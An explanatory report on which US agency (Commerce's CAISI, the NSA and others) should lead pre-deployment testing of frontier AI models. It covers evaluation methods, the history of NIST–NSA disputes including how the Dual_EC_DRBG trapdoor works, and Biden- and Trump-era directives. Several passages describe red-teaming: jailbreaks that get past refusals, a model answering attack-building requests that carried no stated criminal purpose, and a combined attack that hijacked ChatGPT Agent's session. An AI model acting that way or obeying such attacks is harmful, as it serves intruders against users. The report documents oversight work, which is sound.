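# Which US agency should lead the testing of frontier AI models: Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the White House

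## What the government tests, and which agencies claim the task

Several US government offices and agencies test, or want to test, the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models) before their developers release them. The two main claimants are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency, which also defends classified systems. Congress has never named a lead agency to answer for the task and issue its decisions, and officials have fought over the role since April 2026. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, May 2026) quotes a source who called the contest a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump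 signed on June 2, 2026, gave the NSA's director one important decision and divided the rest of the work among half a dozen offices.

The government tests frontier models out of concern that skills useful to customers can also help criminals and hostile states. A model that helps maintainers find flaws in their software can also help an intruder find them, and a model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may help someone plan an attack. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models and report their methods and findings in documents called system cards. Government evaluators add a check by people who are not selling the model. They also know things that companies do not, especially about weapons and how foreign intelligence services break into networks.

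CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Since autumn 2026, its official title has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### From access to report

A pre-deployment evaluation measures what a model can do, and how well its protections hold, before release. CAISI cannot demand access to a model and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. TheE type of access matters because companies train models to refuse certain requests and add separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. To measure what a model could do for someone who got past these protections, evaluators need them weakened or switched off. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, reports that developers "frequently" supply such versions (NIST, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute has had even more access. According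 to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and let it see the reasoning of the company's internal safety monitors.

The government needs no agreement with a developer to test a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model within three weeks of its release and ran it on rented servers. This test took place after deployment, but the methods are the same as for tests before deployment.

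Evaluators then choose tasks, many of them from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a set way of marking the answers. In cybersecurity, a common type is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also included a larger kind of test, a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No defenders monitor the simulation, so completing it shows only that a model can beat a weakly guarded network. Evaluators also keep some tasks secret, because public ones may have been in a model's training data. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at coding on standard benchmarks, but CAISI, using its own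 unpublished benchmark, found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

Hacking gets most of the attention, but evaluators also test models' knowledge of biology and chemistry. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry-risk benchmark made through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is slow work. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators set it up badly, so the result of any short test is closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than an upper one. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British institutes were then called, described the routine in their joint report on OpenAI's o1. Staff tried the model on practice tasks, read the results by hand, adjusted the instructions and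 the software around the model, and ran the full set. They then found more bugs, fixed what they could and ran everything again. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so the staff built in ways for it to recover from errors. They still warned that users with more time would probably get more out of it.

Evaluators leave the protections on when they test a model's safeguards. They send requests that the model ought to refuse, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get around a refusal. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but it never refused when CAISI asked for the technical work of building an attack without stating a criminal purpose. Evaluators may also attack the product around the model. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a trick on the AI itself. The attack worked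 about half the time and could give an intruder control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The team that tested o1 gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks. o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten tries, a measure called Pass@10, compared with 35% for the best older model in the comparison. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read the transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were, so the agencies now at odds were sharing this work in 2024.

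The two institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release. CAISI may later publish a report, but the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. The o1 report has a disclaimer against reading its results as a sign that the model is safe or fit for release.

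In an invented example, a developer lends CAISI a model called Heron for ten days, and CAISI picks 20 hacking tasks. On a trial run Heron solves four. The transcripts show that it keeps typing commands in a format the testing software cannot read, so the staff rewrite the instructions and run every task ten times, for 200 attempts in all. Heron now solves six tasks on every attempt, six more on two attempts in ten, and eight never. Its success rate per attempt is (60 + 12) / 200 = 36%. Its Pass@10 score is 12 / 20 = 60%, which is more worrying because an intruder can usually try again. By the formula in the o1 report (the standard deviation across tasks, divided by the square root of one less than the number of tasks), the standard error of the Pass@10 score is about 11 percentage points, so an older model that scores 45% may be hardly worse. With the filters back on, Heron refuses 48 of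 50 criminal requests, but a jailbreak copied from the internet gets answers to ten of the 50.

### Classified and unclassified testing

CAISI could run all of Heron's test in an ordinary office and publish the results, but some tests have to be classified. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct has to compare it with secret designs, and a hacking test that copies a real intelligence operation would reveal the operation. Classified testing therefore needs staff with security clearances and approved computers, and only people with permission can see the findings. Outsiders cannot check whether the tasks were realistic or the scoring fair. Even the developer may not see the findings, since under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) the government shares its classified cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate".

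Whether a test is classified does not by itself settle which agency should be in charge, because Commerce's testing office can work in both settings. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's job is to "lead unclassified evaluations" and to coordinate with the intelligence agencies. That mission statement leans toward giving Commerce the unclassified work and the NSA the classified work. But CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

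### Four jobs that "leading evaluation" can mean

Whether Heron's 60% is a concern depends on the threshold officials set. It would be above a threshold of half the tasks but below one of three-quarters. Someone has to set that threshold, and someone may then advise the developer to wait, or try to stop the release if the developer goes ahead anyway. People who argue about who should "lead" often mean different jobs, which rely on different legal powers.

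Government testing of AI models depends mostly on developers' consent. No federal statute obliges a developer to submit a model for testing, and the access scheme in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. However, Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments, which the order requires even for companies that do not join the scheme. The NSA can presumably test any model on public sale.

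**Setting the threshold of concern** is the task the order assigns most clearly, though only for hacking. Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the classified benchmark after consulting NIST and two White House offices. The NSA's director then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST is not among the officials whom the director must consult on that determination. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) finds it notable that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body, makes the final decision. It is less clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets the order as giving the director that decision too, but the wording fits a narrower reading, in which the director sets the threshold and "the Federal Government" works out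 with each developer whether a model meets it. The order sets no threshold for biological, chemical or nuclear risks.

**Advising on a release, or approving it,** is the task with the least basis in law. No statute requires federal approval before a developer releases a model, and the order's own terms bar reading it as authority for a licensing or permit system. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before it goes to trusted partners, the organizations that get early access. Officials can raise objections during that time, but the developer decides. When Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it presented the decision as its own in the system card. No single agency represents the government during the 30 days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the scheme's unpublished rules spread the review across various administration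 officials and exclude open models.

**Restricting a model** is the only job backed by legal compulsion, which comes from laws written for other purposes. Commerce can use export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. In 2026 it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, as Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The Pentagon can label a company a supply-chain risk, which threatens its government business. It did that to Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over military uses, but a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Neither tool depends on an evaluation, so an agency could run every test in the country and still have no say over a ban.

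### The claimants

The Commerce Department has two interests in testing, held by different offices. NIST is its measurement and standards body, and CAISI, with a staff of roughly 30, is the AI industry's main point of contact in government. CAISI's claim to the task rests on its agreements with developers and its testing experience. It also chairs the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that tests models for national-security risks and had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, aims to keep powerful technology away from adversaries and can do so without running a testing program.

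The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. The agency breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is relevant to both. Its AI Security Center works with companies on securing advanced AI and the data centers that run it. A top official said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, not just the few that may cross its threshold (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

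CISA, in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. A model that is better at hacking would threaten these systems first, so CISA wants early warning. The Treasury looks after the stability of the financial system, and banks are an obvious target. The order also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws, though it had not specifically requested money for this in its 2027 budget.

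The Energy Department has the narrowest claim, but its expertise is perhaps the hardest to replace. Its laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so its scientists can tell whether a model's answers about them are right. Ten of its laboratories joined the TRAINS Taskforce at the start.

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The Director's office became a contender in May 2026, when the National Cyber Director proposed putting a new testing center there. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought the idea sensible for cybersecurity but objected to intelligence agencies running all the testing. He argued that no single agency has all the expertise, and that the NSA is not an obvious source of expertise on biological and chemical weapons.

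The National Cyber Director coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House, and the president's science adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, does the same for research and technology. The order gives both a say, and both are closer to the president than any testing office is. That closeness may now matter more than the order's wording. In November 2026, two former officials said that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

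The table sets the claimants against the four jobs, as the order and the agencies' public roles stood in December 2026.

| Agency | Measuring | Setting the cyber threshold | Advising on release | Restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI (Commerce) | Lead unclassified tests; some classified work | NIST consulted on the benchmark only | Feedback to developers | No power |
| BIS (Commerce) | No assigned role | No assigned role | No assigned role | Export controls |
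| NSA (Defense) | Classified cyber benchmark, with Treasury and CISA | Director decides | Helps design the 30-day scheme | None of its own; the Pentagon can label a supplier a risk |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helps build the benchmark; experts review tests | Director consulted | Helps design the 30-day scheme | Can bind civilian agencies, not developers |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark | No named part in the final decision | Helps design the 30-day scheme | No power under the order |
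| Energy and its laboratories | Nuclear and other expertise through TRAINS | No named role | No named role | No power under the order |
| Director of National Intelligence | Proposed home for a testing center | No named role | No named role | No power under the order |
| National Cyber Director and science adviser (White House) | Consulted on the benchmark | Consulted | Consulted on the 30-day scheme | No power under the order |

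## 1984 to 2014: Commerce and the NSA contest computer security standards

In the 1980s, long before either tested an AI model, the Commerce Department and the NSA disagreed over who should write security standards for the government's civilian computers. Commerce's National Bureau of Standards, renamed NIST in 1988, already wrote such standards, while the NSA protected classified information. A great deal of government data, such as tax files and flight-safety records, fell between these two roles because it was not classified but could do harm if misused.

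### Reagan's directive, NSDD-145

President Reagan extended the NSA's role to much of this data in September 1984, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) argued that foreign spies could easily tap computer networks, and that unclassified items could reveal secrets when combined. The directive therefore covered "sensitive, but unclassified" government information whose loss could harm national security. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for computer security, with authority to "review and approve all standards". The Bureau of Standards could issue only security standards that a steering group approved. The president's national security adviser chaired the group, and the secretary of commerce had no seat on it.

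Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, later wrote in a memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive and that it removed the Bureau from the job. The privacy group EPIC obtained the memo and quotes it in *Computer Security Act of 1987*.

The directive did address a real weakness. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) had surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every system vulnerable, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). Only two had adequate staff training. Defense officials told the committee that the NSA had the experience to fix these problems.

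The GAO was more cautious. Reed (1985), in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, called the directive a positive step but complained that nobody had defined "national security interest". Read broadly, the term could cover the Transportation Department's records on hazardous materials or the Federal Reserve's on monetary policy. Reed also noted that the Bureau of Standards was already responsible for writing computer security standards, and that ten of the 22 members of the committee running the new policy came from the Defense Department.

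Some members of Congress disliked the administration's approach. Representative Dan Glickman noted that officials could avoid public notice and congressional oversight by calling a rule a national security directive. Representative Jack Brooks complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything."

In October 1986, National Security Adviser John Poindexter made matters worse for the administration by issuing the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986). The policy extended the category to economic, financial, agricultural and many other kinds of government information. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, told Congress that the definition covered any data worth spending money on. The company behind the Nexis news database feared controls on what it could sell. Poindexter's successor,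 Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 while negotiating with the committees considering Glickman's bill to give the Bureau the lead.

### The Computer Security Act of 1987

The bill became law in January 1988. U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) made the Bureau responsible for security standards covering sensitive information in federal computers. It excluded classified systems, as well as military and intelligence systems such as those that control weapons. The secretary of commerce would issue the standards and could make them binding on federal agencies. Only the president could overrule the secretary. The president could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress and the public promptly after using it.

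The act kept the NSA involved as an adviser. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that it judged them suitable for sensitive civilian information. Federal agencies had to send their security plans to both institutions for comment, and the NSA got a seat on a new advisory board in the Commerce Department. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology explained that the Bureau would treat the NSA's guidelines "as advisory" and have final authority.

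General William Odom, the NSA's director, objected that the government would end up with two bodies doing the same work, one for civilian agencies and one for the military. Kammer thought the two would complement each other, but he admitted that the NSA had technical skills the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire. The act put the agency with less expertise in charge of the one with more, an arrangement that is hard to sustain in practice.

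### The 1989 memorandum

Within 15 months, the two agencies wrote their own account of the new arrangement in a memorandum of understanding. Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, and the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman, signed it in March 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989).

The memorandum set up a working group of six people, three from each agency. If NIST wanted to develop a new way of encrypting civilian data, the group had to review the idea before NIST made it public, to make sure it was consistent with national security. If the two agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved, so the NSA could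 delay a project by disagreeing with it.

GAO's Milton Socolar told Congress in May 1989 that this seemed to give the NSA more than the consultative role set out in the act. The act let the president reject a standard after Commerce had issued it, but required notice to Congress. The memorandum made it possible to stop a standard earlier, when Congress might never hear of it. NIST replied that the clause applied only to proposed research in new areas. Socolar (1989) answered in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* that the NSA could still delay work that NIST thought worthwhile.

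Socolar also complained that NIST had promised to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer systems without checking them, and to ask for the NSA's help on all matters of cryptography. Another of his complaints was that the memorandum listed research for the NSA but no matching research for NIST. The memorandum did not legally bind the secretary of commerce, so a determined secretary could still have kept the authority in the act. But it left the NSA with "an influence the act was designed to diminish".

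In 2014 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten reexamined the memorandum in his contribution to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a report on NIST's cryptography work by its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He wrote that any NSA veto would have been inappropriate and possibly against the statute. The agencies had replaced the memorandum in 2010. The matching clause in the new version kept the review before publication but dropped the appeal and the freeze.

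### Digital signatures and the Clipper chip

Two projects of the 1990s made outsiders more suspicious. The first was the Digital Signature Standard, a method of proving who sent a message and that nobody had altered it. Companies had asked NIST for a public-key method that could also deliver the encryption keys two parties need to communicate secretly, but NIST gave them an NSA design that could only sign messages. Most companies used RSA, a rival method that could do both. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another contributor to the 2014 review, recalled that many in the industry thought the NSA wanted to slow the spread of encryption. In answers kept in the PRIVACY Forum archive, the NSA defended its role by citing the 1987 act, which told NIST to draw on NSA guidelines.

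The second was the Clipper chip. AT&T had planned to sell a device that scrambled phone calls, then switched to a version with a sealed government-approved chip. The chip's encryption was stronger than the existing standard's, but two government agencies, one of them NIST, each held part of a master key. With a court order, investigators could combine the parts and listen in. NIST also published a standard for the scheme even though the encryption algorithm was classified, so outsiders could not examine it. Companies and some members of Congress fought the plan, and it had ended by the early 2000s.

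Some of the NSA's help did improve security. In the 1970s it changed the inner workings of the Data Encryption Standard without explaining why, and many people suspected sabotage. Academic cryptographers later discovered a new kind of attack, which the NSA had known about years earlier, and realized that the changes protected against it. But the NSA had also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break, and Felten knew of no technical reason for that.

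### How Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a trapdoor

Encryption software makes its secret keys from the output of a random-number generator, and anyone who can predict that output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that approved four generators, including one the NSA had contributed, the Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator (Dual_EC_DRBG).

The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A rule defines how to add two points to get a third. Adding a point Q to itself *s* times gives *s*Q. A computer can calculate *s*Q quickly even when *s* is enormous, but finding *s* from Q and *s*Q would take longer than the age of the universe on a curve of the size NIST used.

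The standard gives everyone the same two points, P and Q. The generator also keeps a secret number *s*, called its state. In each round it does two things:

- It computes *s*Q, takes the x-coordinate, drops the first 16 bits and gives out the rest as random output.
- It computes *s*P and takes the x-coordinate as the new value of *s*.

Now suppose that someone knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. The person sees one full output and wants the next state. The output is nearly all of the x-coordinate of *s*Q, so the person tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match points on the curve, and one of these is *s*Q, give or take a sign that makes no difference. Multiplying it by *d* gives

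*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P,

and the x-coordinate of *s*P is the next state. A few more bytes of output show which of the candidates was right. From then on the person can compute everything the generator will produce, unless the user adds fresh randomness. Getting hold of one output is not hard, because common internet protocols send some random numbers in the open before they use others as secrets.

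A toy example of the trick uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 17, and omits the step of dropping bits. The designer picks Q = (5, 1) and a secret *d* = 3, and publishes P = 3Q = (10, 6). A user's generator is in state 5. It computes 5Q = (9, 16) and outputs 9, then computes 5P = (3, 16) and moves to state 3. The designer sees the 9, finds the point (9, 16), and triples it to get (3, 16), which reveals the new state, 3. The designer can then predict the next output, which is 10, the x-coordinate of 3Q.

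Anyone could find *d* on a curve this small by trying every multiple of Q, but the best known method takes about 2^128 steps on the smallest curve in NIST's standard. A designer avoids that work by choosing *d* first and calculating one point from the other.

Users had no way to tell whether anyone had done this. Some *d* linking P and Q always exists on these curves, so the risk depends on whether somebody knows it. Points chosen with a secret *d* look the same as points chosen at random, and the generator runs identically in both cases, so no test of the software could reveal the difference. The only protection was evidence of how the points were generated, such as a public procedure that derived them from a known starting value. NIST had no such evidence. The NSA had supplied the points and told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way.

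### The warnings and the withdrawal

In October 2004 NIST's staff asked Cygnacom, a security company, where the points came from and learned that the NSA had told the company not to discuss the matter, according to the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel's report for the Visiting Committee. By 2005 members of the industry committee drafting a parallel standard knew that a trapdoor was possible. In 2006 researchers found a separate flaw, a slight bias in the output. Dropping more bits in each round would have removed the bias. It would also have made a trapdoor impractical, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of candidates to try. The NSA maintained that no fix was needed, and NIST accepted that.

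NIST let users generate their own points, but products needed the original ones to get NIST's validation, and the standard discouraged the use of others. The NSA argued that keeping its points would protect existing investment, since the Defense Department already used the algorithm. Preneel thought this argument was very weak. Two computers do not need to generate the same random numbers to communicate, so new points would not have broken anything.

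In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft brought the problem to a wider audience in a short talk at the CRYPTO conference. They showed how someone with the secret number could predict the generator's output, but did not claim that anyone had the number. When the security writer Bruce Schneier repeated the warning in *Wired*, NIST answered that it had no evidence that anyone knew the number and no plans to withdraw the generator. More than 50 validated products eventually included the generator, and it was the default in some versions of a widely used software library from the company RSA.

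That changed in September 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents described an NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence technical standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft revision of the standard.

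### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the agency's outside advisory board to find out what had gone wrong, and the board recruited seven experts. They did not fully agree. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a trapdoor. Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately weakened the algorithm. Preneel called NIST negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. The experts worked quickly and mostly from briefings. The NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before releasing it, and sent nobody to the main meeting.

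The experts had less doubt that NIST had depended on the NSA. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves on staff at the time of the decision, so its staff concentrated on the other three generators and left this one to the NSA. They also kept poor records of the objections. They told the experts that they had asked themselves whether there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked, "Should we include an algorithm in our standards that could have ..." Felten wrote that trusting the NSA's points would have been a mistake even if the NSA were innocent, because the mere appearance of a possible trapdoor worked against wide adoption of the standard.

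NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could keep taking the NSA's advice, but had to be able to judge it and "reject it when warranted". It recommended more expert staff and asked NIST's leaders to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA on standards where it hindered NIST's work. Congress had repeated that requirement in a 2002 law. Preneel would ideally have ended it. Lipner wanted to keep the advice and send serious disputes to the White House. Ellen Richey of Visa opposed appeals to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit. NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments after the review.

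### How far the precedent applies to AI

This history gives little reason to think people will trust a testing agency simply because it is civilian. The standard carried NIST's name, and NIST's reputation suffered, even though Felten believed its staff had acted in good faith. CAISI would run a similar risk if it used test tasks or scores from the NSA and could not explain where they came from.

A law alone would not prevent this. NIST had held the final say over these standards by law since 1988, but it still deferred to the NSA in 2006 because it lacked the staff to check what the NSA told it. CAISI is small and has no comparable law, so it is in a weaker position than NIST was.

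A trapdoor gives its maker secret access to everyone who adopts the standard, perhaps for decades, since old algorithms stay in products long after NIST retires them. Testing an AI model doesn't give anyone that kind of access, so the comparison is limited. A biased evaluator could still misreport what a model can do, or keep quiet about software flaws the model had found, which is the worry people now have about the NSA. The damage would probably be shorter-lived, because developers replace their models within months.

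It might also be harder to notice. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the published standard to show the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG, but no outsider can examine the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 in the same way. NIST's most trusted encryption standards came out of open competitions, in which cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's designs. CAISI could similarly let outsiders criticize its hacking tests, except for the tasks it needs to keep secret. NIST could have asked university mathematicians to check the NSA's curve points, but CAISI has no comparable outside community to ask whether a model's advice on a nuclear bomb design is correct.

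## 2023 to 2025: Commerce becomes the developers' point of contact

Congress gave NIST its lead on civilian computer security by law, but President Biden gave Commerce its lead on AI testing through an executive order in October 2023 and a memorandum a year later. A president can issue such documents without Congress, and a successor can cancel them the same way. President Trump has since cancelled both.

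### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave Commerce two jobs related to testing. Working through NIST, the department had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology. The second job was to collect information that developers were required to provide.

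Biden based this compulsory part on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defense. The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Their developers had to tell Commerce about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of their own red-team tests.

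It is hard to know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until Commerce could write a better definition. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report them too. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would take between 11 and 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

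The order required companies to report the results of their own tests, so a developer could comply without giving any government employee access to the model. The Energy Department had to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The provisions on testing and reporting did not mention the NSA. Commerce set the reporting thresholds, though it had to consult the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and other officials.

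### The AI Safety Institute and its first agreements

In the same week, the Department of Commerce announced that the United States would create an AI Safety Institute at NIST, and welcomed Britain's launch of a similar body. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later chose Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* describes the institute's purpose as helping to carry out the duties that Biden's order had assigned to Commerce, so the institute's mandate depended on the order from the start.

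The order did not give the institute access to any models, so it had to ask for them. On August 29, 2024, it announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first agreements of their kind between the US government and AI companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

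The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). If either company had stopped sending models, the institute could not have taken it to court. NIST's announcement did not mention any right to delay a release or any duty on the companies to act on the institute's suggestions.

### The 2024 memorandum's division of labor

The executive order had also called for a national security memorandum on AI, as the think tank CSIS notes in CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The Biden administration released it on October 24, 2024. This document, known as NSM-25, divided the testing of frontier models among the agencies. It made the institute the "primary United States Government point of contact" for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The White House text set these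 tasks and deadlines:

| Type of test | Agency in charge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests of cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks | AI Safety Institute | Tests of at least two models before release, by April 2025 |
| Classified cyber tests | NSA, through its AI Security Center and in coordination with the institute | Ability to test quickly, by February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological tests, classified and unclassified | Energy Department, in coordination with the institute and the NSA | Ability to test by February 2025; first evaluations by April 2025 |
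| Classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, jointly | A plan by May 2025; an Energy Department pilot project by July 2025 |

Other provisions required any agency that tested an AI system for safety to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on the government's recommendations. Once a year it would report to the president on what the tests had found and whether the testing methods were good enough.

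The institute's role did not stop agencies from running their own tests on models they were thinking of buying, even before release. The institute was also not responsible for judging whether a model was fit for military or intelligence work.

NSM-25 gave Commerce a stronger position than NIST's 1989 memorandum with the NSA, which had let the NSA delay NIST's projects by objecting to them. It required the NSA to coordinate with the institute and send it test results. However, the testing provisions had no procedure for settling disagreements, and the exception for classified information could have kept the most important results from staff without clearances.

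Every deadline in the table fell after Biden left office on January 20, 2025, so it was up to the Trump administration to meet them.

This division of labor is no longer in force as a presidential directive. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance, with no exception for the testing roles. This ended the duty to share results within 30 days and the president's instruction that developers should deal mainly with Commerce. The new memorandum is not addressed to the secretary of commerce, but it asks the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security. It also promised a classified annex, which could contain new assignments that the public cannot see.

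The agencies could keep testing. NSPM-11 does not change any authority that an agency has by law, and developers can still send models to the institute, now called CAISI, under their own agreements. But if the NSA declined to share a test result with CAISI today, CAISI could no longer cite NSM-25 to get it.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to help the agencies work together. NIST presented it as a way to carry out the new memorandum.

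The founding members from the Defense Department included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI. The Energy Department brought in its laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security brought in CISA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) contributed expertise in biology. The group's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members agreed to work together to develop new tests, assess risks and red-team models.

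NIST's announcement listed six participants in its summary, counting the NSA separately from the Defense Department. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, but NIST did not name the new ones. The number of participants is also a poor measure of how much work each agency does, because an agency that lends one biologist for an afternoon could count the same as one that runs a classified laboratory.

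A month later, Trump rescinded the memorandum that the taskforce was meant to carry out, removing part of its basis. NSPM-11 does not mention TRAINS, and its public text does not require the taskforce's members to keep cooperating, though they still can.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first two models the institute tested were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. It tested both with its British counterpart. The Sonnet test took place before NSM-25 existed, so the institute was already testing models when Biden formally assigned it that job.

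Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones. In many tests, the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. According to US AISI and UK AISI's technical report on Sonnet, the testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model answered with some reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command on a sealed-off virtual computer, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

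The table compares each new model with the highest-scoring older model on the same test. The figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
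| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
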